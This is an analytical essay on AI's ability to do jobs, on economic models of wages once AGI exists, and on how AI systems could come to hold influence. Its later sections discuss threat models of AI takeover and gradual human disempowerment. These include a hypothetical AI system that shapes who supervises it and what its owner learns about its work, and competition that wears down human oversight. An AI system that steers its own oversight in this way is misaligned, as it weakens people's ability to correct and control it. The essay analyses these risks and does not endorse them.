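In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project, including choosing what to try. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days, then had the original authors review the papers the agents produced. The reviewers rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and answered criticism by adding caveats. Both runs ended hours before the deadline, with more than half of the budget for running the models unspent. The agents seemed to lack persistence and judgement more than knowledge. However, the sample is tiny, and the reviewers knew that AI had written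 the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Nobody has a reliable measure of how fast models are improving at this kind of work.

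One technical reason for the difference is that developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can recognise success. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other work. The METR doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how soon AI will manage a department or choose a research programme.

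Cost matters as well as quality. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR measured this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spent roughly $2,500 worth of time for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had horizons from $0 to $3,300. The models could find small improvements cheaply, but people were better value for harder ones.

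Those models date from before the autumn of 2026, and prices have fallen sharply since. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches the earlier GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of ability, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Hanson's example assumed that computer prices would halve every two years. Cuts of this size between one model and the next would make machines cost less than human wages much sooner than in his example, wherever the quality is already good enough.

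### Why tests of paid work disagree

Two tests from 2025 gave very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and asked other professionals to compare AI output with human output without knowing which was which. At its launch in September 2025, the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's on just under half of the tasks. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects in fields like architecture, video and game design. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. The same generation of AI achieved both scores, though they are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

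GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test different kinds of work. A GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, and the result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which language models handle well. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may require several kinds of specialist software, and the agent has to notice whether a building looks right or the sound matches the picture. One corrupted file or missing room can make the whole delivery worthless. These are also finished projects that clients paid for, while a GDPval task might be only one part of someone's work for the week. The complete projects are the better guide for step 1, which is about jobs, though the separate tasks may better predict how much a professional will use AI.

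IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes GDPval v2, an internal follow-up to GDPval with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor, but this doesn't show whether it beats professionals. On a test of analysis from real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would score about 91 per cent on any one attempt. The lower figure would matter more to an employer who needed the right answer every time.

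The choice of tasks matters just as much. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields in which they expect advanced AI to earn the most, including chip design, law, finance and biology, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12 per cent, but they designed the test to be hard for the strongest models, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do only 12 per cent of professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is only one small research organisation, but its comparison is close to the one an employer would make before replacing somebody.

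### From more code to more software

Programming should be the easiest case for step 1, because programmers adopted AI early and computers can check much of their work. The first careful evidence came from a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, in which experienced developers took about 20 per cent *longer* when they used them. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's revised view of February 2026, that AI probably sped developers up more by then than a year earlier. METR called its new data very weak evidence for the size of the change because of selection effects. For example, if the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, an experiment that forbids it on some tasks will miss them.

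A large gain in coding speed may not produce much more finished software. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that writing code takes a third of the time a firm needs for a release, and AI makes that part three times as fast. The other two-thirds, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before. Each release then takes 78 per cent of the original time, so the firm can produce only about 29 per cent more releases. An AI system that wrote code better than most programmers would not replace this firm's software team, although it would come much closer if it could also review and test as well as it writes.

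### Medicine and physical work

In June 2025 Microsoft reported a comparison between its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis about 85 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent for the physicians. Diagnosis is central to a doctor's job, but the comparison favoured the system, because the physicians could not consult outside resources, and a generalist would normally send a very unusual case to a specialist. The simulated patients also answered every question, and the test did not involve examining real people, treating them or persuading them to follow the treatment.

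There is less evidence about physical work. Artificial Analysis has an early robotics test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on it and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, and the company is already adding harder tasks. These scores don't come close to showing that a machine can do the job of a plumber, who works in many different buildings, or a nurse, who cares for many different patients.

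### Where the line runs

Step 1 requires machines to do better than the people who hold the jobs. Doing better than most people in general is an easy standard, because most people can't program or diagnose a rare disease at all. AI already outperforms most practitioners at many well-specified programming tasks, and perhaps at diagnosis from simulated cases. In mathematics, as Rodriguez notes, it has helped settle a problem that had been unsolved for 87 years. It is useful but unreliable at assignments that take a specialist several hours, and weaker than good professionals at choosing what to work on, recognising a poor result and finishing a messy project. It also can't do most physical work. Step 1 is therefore true of many tasks in late 2026, but not of most jobs.

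If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass a working month (about 167 hours) in nine or ten months and a working year (2,000 hours) in a little under two years. If it doubled every seven months, the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to pass a working month and three and a half years to pass a working year. These estimates are for checkable tasks with a 50% success rate, so AI systems would take longer to do whole jobs reliably. How much longer depends mostly on how soon they can exercise good judgement, for which there is the least evidence, and for physical jobs also on how quickly manufacturers can build capable robots.

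## What happens to human wages when machines can do almost any job?

Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. The usual explanation is that, for the most part, machines have so far complemented workers more than they have substituted for them. A machine substitutes for a worker when it does the worker's task, and complements a worker when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. A mechanical digger replaces twenty men with shovels, but it makes its driver far more productive and also helps the surveyor who marks out the trench. If AGIs substituted for workers more than they complemented them, people would lose bargaining power as their reliance on machines grew.

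### Hanson's growth model

The paper in which Hanson compared people with computers job by job, a manuscript from 1998, begins with a simpler model of the whole economy. It takes a standard equation for output and changes one term:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

*Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, one per cent more labour yields about 0.25 per cent more output. The inputs multiply each other, so adding computers makes an extra hour of labour worth more. Ordinary computers therefore complement workers.

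Hanson changes *L* by splitting it into *H* + *U*, where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace people. Because he adds the two, an hour of work from a smart machine counts exactly as much as an hour from a person.

In a competitive economy, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which here is α*Y*/*L*. As long as smart machines cost too much to build, *U* is zero and the wage is α*Y*/*H*, a fixed fraction of output per person. Anything that raises output per person, including cheaper computers, then raises wages by the same proportion.

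This stops when computers get so cheap that a smart machine can earn back its cost at the going wage. Investors then keep building them until one more would earn only what it costs to own. That cost is the interest on the purchase price plus the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper, and if interest rates are steady, both fall with the price. A person doing the same work can't charge more than the machine's owner does, so human wages fall with computer prices. If prices halve every two years, a wage of $32 an hour falls to $1 in ten years.

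Output meanwhile grows much faster. In the model its growth rate is

*g* = (*t* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

where *t* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *h* is the growth of the human population, and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall. When smart machines take every job, labour's exponent passes to the computers: α becomes 0, and γ becomes the old α and γ added together. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1 per cent a year and population growing by 1.5 per cent. Prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of about 34.7 per cent a year. Growth before the change is therefore (1 + 0.38 + 0.69)/0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year, and growth after it is (1 + 9.36)/0.23, or 45 per cent.

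People might still do some jobs even if machines could do them. Hanson suggests that customers may value the status of being served by a real person. If such jobs had an exponent of 0.05 and computers had the remaining 0.20, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18.

| | Human exponent | Computer exponent | Growth per year | Output doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
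| No smart machines | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years | rise about 3% a year |
| Smart machines in every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months | halve every two years |
| Some jobs exclusively human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months | rise about 30% a year |

If some jobs can be done only by humans, the economy grows moderately slower, but wages rise rapidly instead of falling, because spending on those jobs grows with the economy while the number of people who can do them grows slowly. Wages could still drop at first. If labour's exponent fell from 0.25 to 0.05 overnight, they would fall by 80 per cent and take about five and a half years to recover.

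Hanson calls his parameter values conservative, but the model is very sensitive to its assumptions. In a version where technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate, lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. He also assumes that people can build machines instantly and that the machines never wear out. To show that such fast growth was not absurd, he cited his own projection from historical trends, in which the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. He said that date was very uncertain, and in late 2026 the world economy is growing far more slowly than that. The model is most useful for explaining how wages can rise for a long time and then fall without any change in the underlying economic rules.

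### The fate of the horse

Bostrom uses the history of horses to show that technology can first complement labor and later substitute for it. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced on the blog Afflictor, he notes that carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Owners sold many of the unwanted horses to meatpackers because no other work would cover the animals' upkeep.

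Before the decline, the population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026). Railways spread across the country in the same decades. Trains took over the long journeys but created other work for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the station. In 1915, someone could have cited 75 years of evidence that machines were good for horses.

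*Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the conditions for Bostrom's forecast for people: cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid introduction, little regulation and strong protection of property rights. Under these conditions, wages would settle at around the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a person needs to live. Regulation could prevent this by reserving jobs for people, and slow introduction would at least delay it. Property rights matter because the owners of the machines would collect the income that workers used to earn.

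He also makes an exception for work that customers want done by humans. People already pay more for some handmade goods, and in future they might prefer human athletes, artists, lovers and leaders to equally capable machines. A concert audience may want a musician who actually experiences the music, and some religious groups might reject machine-made goods. Bostrom doubts that many people would hold these preferences if the machine versions were much better, and adds that designers might build machines with the same inner experiences as a human performer.

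Horses survive mainly because people like riding and racing them. Bostrom concedes that the comparison is inexact because nobody has invented a complete substitute for a horse. He thinks demand for real horses would probably fall further if a cheap machine ran on hay and looked, felt and smelled like a horse.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives better reasons to doubt the analogy between workers and horses. A farmer can drive a tractor, which a horse can't, and farmers still make a living although food has become very cheap, because each of them now produces so much. People can also move into new occupations. Unlike horses, they own the machines that could replace them, at least for now, and will spend some of the extra income on services that only other people can provide.

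These differences are real, but the first two concern machines that still need a human operator. If an AGI can drive the tractor and learn a new occupation faster than a person can, a person's versatility is worth much less. What people choose to buy is a stronger consideration, and it matches the last row of the table above.

### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Many economists object more generally that people will have useful work even if AGIs are better at everything, because an AGI doing one job can't be doing another. The party that gives up least by doing a task has a comparative advantage in it, even if someone else does it faster, and everyone gains when each party does the tasks where it has that advantage.

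Suppose an AGI does research a thousand times as fast as a person, and care work twice as fast. If a person does an hour of care work in the AGI's place, the AGI saves half an hour, in which it can do as much research as a person could do in 500 hours. The person gives up only one hour of their own research, so it makes sense for the person to do the care work and the AGI to do the research.

If an AGI can do an hour of a carer's work in half an hour, nobody would pay the carer more for that hour than half an hour of the AGI's time costs. If anyone can rent as many AGIs as they like for $1 an hour, the carer can earn at most $0.50 an hour. If computing is so scarce that an hour of the AGI's time is worth $100 in research, the carer can earn up to $50 an hour. The AGI is equally fast at care work in both cases, its speed at research is also unchanged, and the carer has the same comparative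 advantage, but the maximum wage is a hundred times higher in the second case.

Barnett (2025, Epoch AI) therefore concludes in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food. Comparative advantage implies that people would be better off trading with AGIs than not trading at all, but not that they could live on what they earned. Barnett is right about the principle, but whether $0.50 an hour would buy enough food also depends on what food costs when machines grow it.

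Tabarrok replies that models like Barnett's treat AGIs and people as perfect substitutes. That would require a constant exchange rate between them, so an AI that did the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without university degrees are only partial substitutes for each other, and AIs differ from people far more than people differ from each other. More AIs would therefore let each person produce more.

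But in the care example the exchange rate is far from constant, at a thousand to one for research and two to one for care, and the person may still earn only $0.50. Uneven abilities determine which job people do, but the price of machine time limits what they earn. Tabarrok grants that people might produce more and earn less if automation made their products cheap enough. His case for high wages therefore depends more on new technology, new investment and demand for human services than on comparative advantage.

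Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why AGIs might not leave all care work to people. If machines produced more and more research while a fixed number of people provided all the care, care would become very expensive, and at some point it would be worth using machines to provide it too. The price of AGIs' time could then affect what people earn from care work. An economy of AGIs would be like a large country in trade theory, which may make both goods when it trades with a small country and so fix their relative price.

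### Three models that disagree about wages

Restrepo generalizes the care example. In his model, AGI can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. A worker's wage is eventually worth no more than the computing power needed to do the same work. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers for their work, falls toward zero because total computing power keeps growing while the amount needed to replace the human workforce does not.

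Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, and that of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18. By these estimates, eight billion brains have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all existing computers. If AGIs needed as much computing as a brain does, workers' share of income could stay high for a long time. But AGIs might need far less, and the long-run computing capacity he cites is 10^54 operations a second.

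Total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could cut themselves off, carry on exactly as before, and produce what they used to earn. If markets are efficient and the group does not do this, its members must be producing at least as much in the AGI economy, and their total pay reflects that. Some workers could still lose badly, because the result holds only for workers as a group. It also requires that people and computing be the only scarce resources, since a separate community would otherwise have to compete with AGIs for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but expects AGIs to increase the supply of such resources.

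Barnett is less hopeful about land. In his basic model, the wage is proportional to *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, including AGIs, *K* is capital, and *a* and *b* are their exponents. Suppose that the exponents of labour, capital and land are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that AGIs make the workforce a hundred times as large. If nothing else changed, wages would fall by 84 per cent. If investors also built a hundred times as much capital, wages would still fall by 37 per cent, because the amount of land would be the same. Technology that made everything 58 per cent more productive would cancel that fall, but it would have to improve again if more AGIs were added.

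When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve or have fewer children, the workforce shrinks, and wages recover. With AGIs, human wages could stay below subsistence, because AGIs would keep working at any wage that covered their energy and hardware, and might bid up the price of land that could otherwise grow food. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He stresses that people might still live well on other income.

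Barnett's long-run argument is that technology can't improve forever. Growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But he agrees that the limits are far off, and that AGI might raise wages for many years before technology approached them. His other worry, that factories, railways and power lines will be much slower to build than AGIs, is the relevant one for whether wages fall within 20 years.

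The speed of investment is central to *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do more of the tasks. In this model, machines and people are equally good at the tasks both can do, and people do the rest. While many tasks remain for people alone, labour is scarce and well paid. As those tasks become fewer, the same number of workers crowd into them, until some must take jobs that machines can also do, and from then on everyone earns only what a machine would.

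Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. With the capital that Korinek and Suh assume at the start of their simulations, and no further investment, wages would collapse once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks, falling to about 64 per cent below their starting level. Building more machines delays the collapse by making workers scarcer relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, which frees up workers.

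Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for how machines take over human tasks. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise at nearly the same rate indefinitely. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse, while output growth reaches 18 per cent a year. If that takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines take over many tasks quickly but find the rest much harder. Wages collapse there too, but start rising again around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

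Even in the optimistic first version, wages peak after about ten years if a tenth of income goes to some resource that nobody can make more of, such as minerals. Labour is then no longer scarce after 25 years. But Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible if society reserves enough "nostalgic jobs", as they call them, for people, such as those of priests and judges.

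In all three models machines can do nearly all work, yet wages may rise, stay flat or collapse, mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what stays scarce. Wages hold up in Restrepo's model because each addition to computing is as productive as the last. In Hanson's model, extra machines become less productive and cheaper to build, and wages fall. Nobody yet knows how scarce land, energy and chips would be in an economy run by AGIs, so it seems premature to be confident that wages would be either high or low.

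### Where the savings go

Albrecht argues that when AI makes something cheaper, customers spend the money they save on something else. He takes a total collapse of demand for labour to mean that nothing anyone buys involves paid human work anywhere in its supply chain, whether to make the product, ship it or clean the building where it was made.

Past changes in spending give Albrecht's argument some support. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929 but now spend about two-thirds of it on services, and service industries pay a larger share of their income to workers. Albrecht cites research that attributes over 75 per cent of such shifts in spending to rising incomes. If relative prices alone had caused them, cheap AI products might draw people back to goods. He also cites an experiment in which people valued artworks more if others could not have them. This exclusivity raised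 the value of human work by 44 per cent, but that of AI work by only 21 per cent.

*Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who similarly expects doctors to become something like therapists, friends and motivational coaches, and rich people to employ many others in personal service. Smart machines would then still complement human workers, but different ones than before.

The best reply that Albrecht considers comes from Philip Trammell, who argues that AI will keep inventing products that compete with human services. The original Coca-Cola once had half the American market for fizzy drinks, but its share fell below 20 per cent as diet drinks, energy drinks and other varieties appeared, even though many customers still liked it. Human services also compete for people's time, since someone who spends an evening at a live concert can't spend it on machine-made entertainment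 that may be better.

Albrecht answers that human labour would still earn a share of income even in an extreme case. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and people did at least 30 per cent of the work in the rest, the labour share would be at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it depends on the two figures he assumes. Human labour could also collapse without its share falling to zero, as horse labour did in the United States, where two million horses were left in the early 1950s.

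Albrecht's more useful point is that a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay. If the share fell from about 53 per cent today to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to become nearly 12 times as large to keep total pay the same. That would take about eight years at the 31 per cent annual growth in the last row of the table, but more than eighty at 3 per cent, and most of today's workers would never see pay recover.

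### What the labour data show so far

The clearest sign of trouble is in office work. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US reported in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from growth between 2005 and 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly held back on hiring rather than laid people off. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while it had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

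This is the pattern we would expect if AI were doing the routine work of junior staff. But the researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. The timing suggests that they do, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was only five months old and AI systems were still too unreliable to replace many office workers. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing as it did before 2020.

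Immigration is another possible factor. UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* reports that employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million the year before. It cites an estimate that the number of foreign-born workers has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025, which one researcher links to tougher immigration policy. This decline might explain slower hiring in general, but it is a less natural explanation for a gap in white-collar work.

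*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations that used AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023 relative to the others, with no detectable change in employment. The fall was 24.3 per cent for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. The comparison is sound only if wages in both groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises in the tight labour market after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown might have happened anyway.

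The labour share has fallen sharply too. The official figure published in September 2026 was 52.8 per cent, the lowest on record, compared with about 65 per cent just after the Second World War, according to Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026). It was 57.7 per cent in early 2020, according to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy*, so about two-fifths of the post-war fall came in little more than six years. Pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, from a peak that Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* puts at about 58 per cent in 1970.

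The decline in workers' share of America's income began half a century ago, so AI can't have started it. Economists blame cheaper computing, foreign competition, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable companies. The recent acceleration is harder to explain, but profits have grown unusually fast, from an average of 9 per cent of domestic income in the year before the pandemic to a record 13.2 per cent. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that the productivity gains so far predate AI.

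AI might also reduce the labour share without replacing anyone. If a chipmaker earns large profits selling chips for new data centres, national income rises, and wages become a smaller part of it even if every worker keeps the same job and salary. The labour share is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks machines have taken over.

Pay has risen even though the share has fallen. According to Hindustan Times, output per hour has risen by 66 per cent since the end of 2000 and hourly pay by 25 per cent after inflation, though part of the difference arises because the two figures use different inflation measures. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September 2026. This looks nothing like an economy in which smart machines can fill every job and wages halve every two years.

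Present wages may still be a poor guide to later ones. In one version of Restrepo's transition, computing is plentiful, and progress depends on people working out how to automate each task. Workers who do the last essential tasks that machines can't do become more and more valuable, until someone automates those tasks and their pay drops suddenly. A high wage might then be a sign that a job is the next one worth automating.

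### High wages would not prevent reliance

People could come to rely on AGIs, in the sense that withdrawing them would cause serious loss, whether wages are high or low. In the last row of Hanson's table, human wages rise by about 30 per cent a year while machines do almost all the work, leaving only a few jobs that customers reserve for people. If the machines stopped, the economy would shrink drastically and wages would too, because the income that pays for human services comes from the machines' output. In such an economy, well-paid people would lose more from switching off AGIs than badly paid people would.

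Low wages would not prove that people relied on AGIs. If machines were only slightly cheaper than people at a job, they could hold wages down while employers still had plenty of capable people to hire instead.

Wages are also an imperfect guide to bargaining power. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as energy, food supply and national security, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality and the arts, which it can do without. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". A violinist might earn more in that world than a power-station engineer does now but have less bargaining power, because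 a strike by violinists would not interrupt the electricity supply.

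## How does doing the work turn into influence?

Power-station engineers can bargain because everyone needs electricity. If AGIs took over the control room, the engineers would lose that bargaining power. The AGIs might gain it, but if they did exactly what the station's owner told them, the owner would gain it instead.

Automation can shift power in several ways. AGIs may decide more outcomes, such as which supplier gets a contract. Workers may lose the leverage they have because employers need them. Owners of AGIs may gain power because they no longer have to persuade employees to cooperate. These changes often happen together, but they don't have to. When a mining company replaces its miners with remote-controlled diggers, the miners lose leverage and the company gains power, but people still make all the decisions.

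Step 3 of the reliance argument is that AGIs come to decide more outcomes. Sotala and Yampolskiy assert this in a single sentence and don't explain how it would happen.

### What it means for AI to gain power

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Bales uses "AI empowerment" to mean that AI systems gain power-to, for example by acquiring money, land or technology that would help with almost any goal.

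Bales points out that the meaning of "power" changes halfway through the argument that people will lose power because AI will gain it and one party's gain is always another's loss. Anyone who comes under another's illegitimate control has lost something by definition. But a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients who recover. An AI system that ran a factory well might likewise leave everybody able to do more.

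Bales describes three ways people could still lose out. In *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer build good lives, perhaps because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Each needs further premises. Incapacitation is more likely if AI systems compete for scarce resources and have goals so broad that no amount of resources is enough. Domination might occur only in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the systems are strong enough to control people but still have something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. Even then, the systems might find that trading with people takes fewer resources and is safer than forcing them.

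Bales is writing about AI systems that actively seize power, which the reliance argument doesn't require. Disenfranchisement is the loss that matters most for step 3. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. People might all live well, but they would have no say in most of what happened.

Only one party can have the final say on a particular question, so the reliance argument can treat AI's gain as people's loss. If a machine has the final say on which supplier to use, for example, the manager has lost it. However, a manager who hands over purchasing has more time for other decisions, so she may have more influence overall. That depends on whether she can still set the terms, judge the results and take the task back.

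### Why a calculator has no influence

Doing work does not by itself give a machine influence. Calculators do a lot of arithmetic, and autopilots do much of the flying on long journeys, yet neither has power over anyone.

Calculators and autopilots have little or no discretion, meaning the ability to choose among several results that would all satisfy an instruction. Replacing a calculator with another that followed instructions equally well would change nothing, because each sum has only one right answer. Replacing an autopilot in the same way would change very little, because the pilots choose the destination and the route. But if a firm asked an AI agent to find a good sales manager, two equally obedient agents might choose different people, and the firm might develop quite differently as a result. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that calculators automated arithmetic but left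 people to decide when and how to use it, whereas AI systems can increasingly do that reasoning as well.

Discretion also has to be used consistently to produce influence. A coin toss decides which football team kicks off, but over a season it favours nobody. An AI model tends to choose the same way each time, and thousands of firms may use copies of the same model. If it slightly favoured applicants who wrote in its own style, those applicants would do better across the whole economy, even if the model had no aims of its own and nobody intended the result.

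The objection is therefore right that work alone doesn't bring influence. Step 3 applies only to work that involves discretion, but a great deal of work does. For example, an accountant decides which doubtful expense to query, and a nurse decides which patient to see first.

### One firm, from assistant to manager

Employers hand over discretion along with tasks because instructions can't cover every case. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses a fictional story to show how this might happen. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years without having to correct it. A company that used to describe each advertisement in detail finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on past successes. Since open-ended tasks require more freedom, the company gives its systems bank accounts, control over other AI systems and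 the power to hire and fire.

A purchasing manager at a furniture maker might start by using an AI assistant to write emails and summarise suppliers' offers. The assistant would do many hours of work but have little influence, because she would still read the offers herself whenever an order was important.

As word spreads that the firm answers every enquiry, it begins to receive 40 offers for each order. The manager asks the assistant for a shortlist of three. She still makes the final choice and signs every contract, but the assistant now rejects 37 offers that no person has looked at. A lot of her influence over who gets the order has passed to the assistant, although nobody's formal authority has changed.

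Over the next year she accepts the assistant's first choice 49 times out of 50. The firm then lets the assistant place orders of up to $5,000 by itself, and later up to $50,000. Although a machine can now spend the firm's money, few orders change, because she was already approving nearly all of them. The firm loses only her review of the one case in 50 in which she disagreed, though those may have been the cases where her review mattered.

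The firm then uses the same system to screen job applicants, and when the manager retires, her successor comes from its shortlist. The owner follows purchasing and hiring through a monthly report that the system writes. The system now influences who supervises it and what they know about its work, and therefore whether the firm keeps it.

The owner still has considerable power. She can set the budget, ban a supplier or buy a different system, and she can produce more furniture with fewer people than before. How useful that power is depends on whether she can tell when something has gone wrong.

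Her employees have lost more. When a dozen people worked in purchasing, any of them who learned that a supplier locked its fire exits could refuse to place the order, persuade colleagues to refuse too, or call a newspaper. The system will object only if its developer or the owner has set it up to. Most of the employees' leverage has gone to the owner, who can now buy from the supplier without convincing anyone.

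### Machine speed

Sotala and Yampolskiy explain this influence mainly in terms of time. As machines become more autonomous, they argue, people have fewer chances to intervene and must rely on the machines to choose well. They mention automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people, and the "flash crash" in the American stock market.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because of rapid automated trading, and soon recovered most of the loss. People could not work out what was happening quickly enough to respond, but computers at the Chicago futures exchange automatically paused trading in an important stock-index contract for five seconds, after which its price began to recover.

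The flash crash only partly supports step 3. Nobody could supervise individual trades at that speed, but people had decided in advance when trading should stop, and their rule worked. Faster machines thus shift human influence from individual decisions to rules set in advance. This works well when people can describe the danger precisely, as with a price that falls too fast. It would be much harder to write a rule that paused a hiring system when it began choosing the wrong sort of people.

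A large volume of decisions, like speed, makes it hard for people to check a system's work. If the furniture maker's system placed 400 orders a day and a person needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take about 33 hours. A person with one hour to spare could check 12. If one order in 1,000 were seriously wrong, random checks would find a bad one about every 83 working days, during which the system would have placed about 33 of them. Random checks are therefore much better at finding common faults than rare ones.

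### Competition and authority

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition will discourage firms from slowing their machines down or hiring more people to check their work, because firms that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to those that don't.

Suppose two freight brokers each make a profit of 3 per cent of revenue and spend 2 per cent of revenue on people who approve every deal. If one dismisses its approvers, it can cut its prices by 2 per cent and make the same profit as before. The other must match those prices, which leaves it a profit of about 1 per cent, or lose customers. Its managers may therefore give up human oversight even if they believe in it.

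But approvers also prevent mistakes. If they save each broker 3 per cent of revenue, a broker that dismisses them becomes less profitable than its more careful competitors. Competition pushes firms to cut oversight only when it costs them more than the mistakes would. Since customers or the public may bear much of the harm, firms will often have too little oversight, but seldom none. The pressure is also weaker in organisations with few competitors, such as a city's water company.

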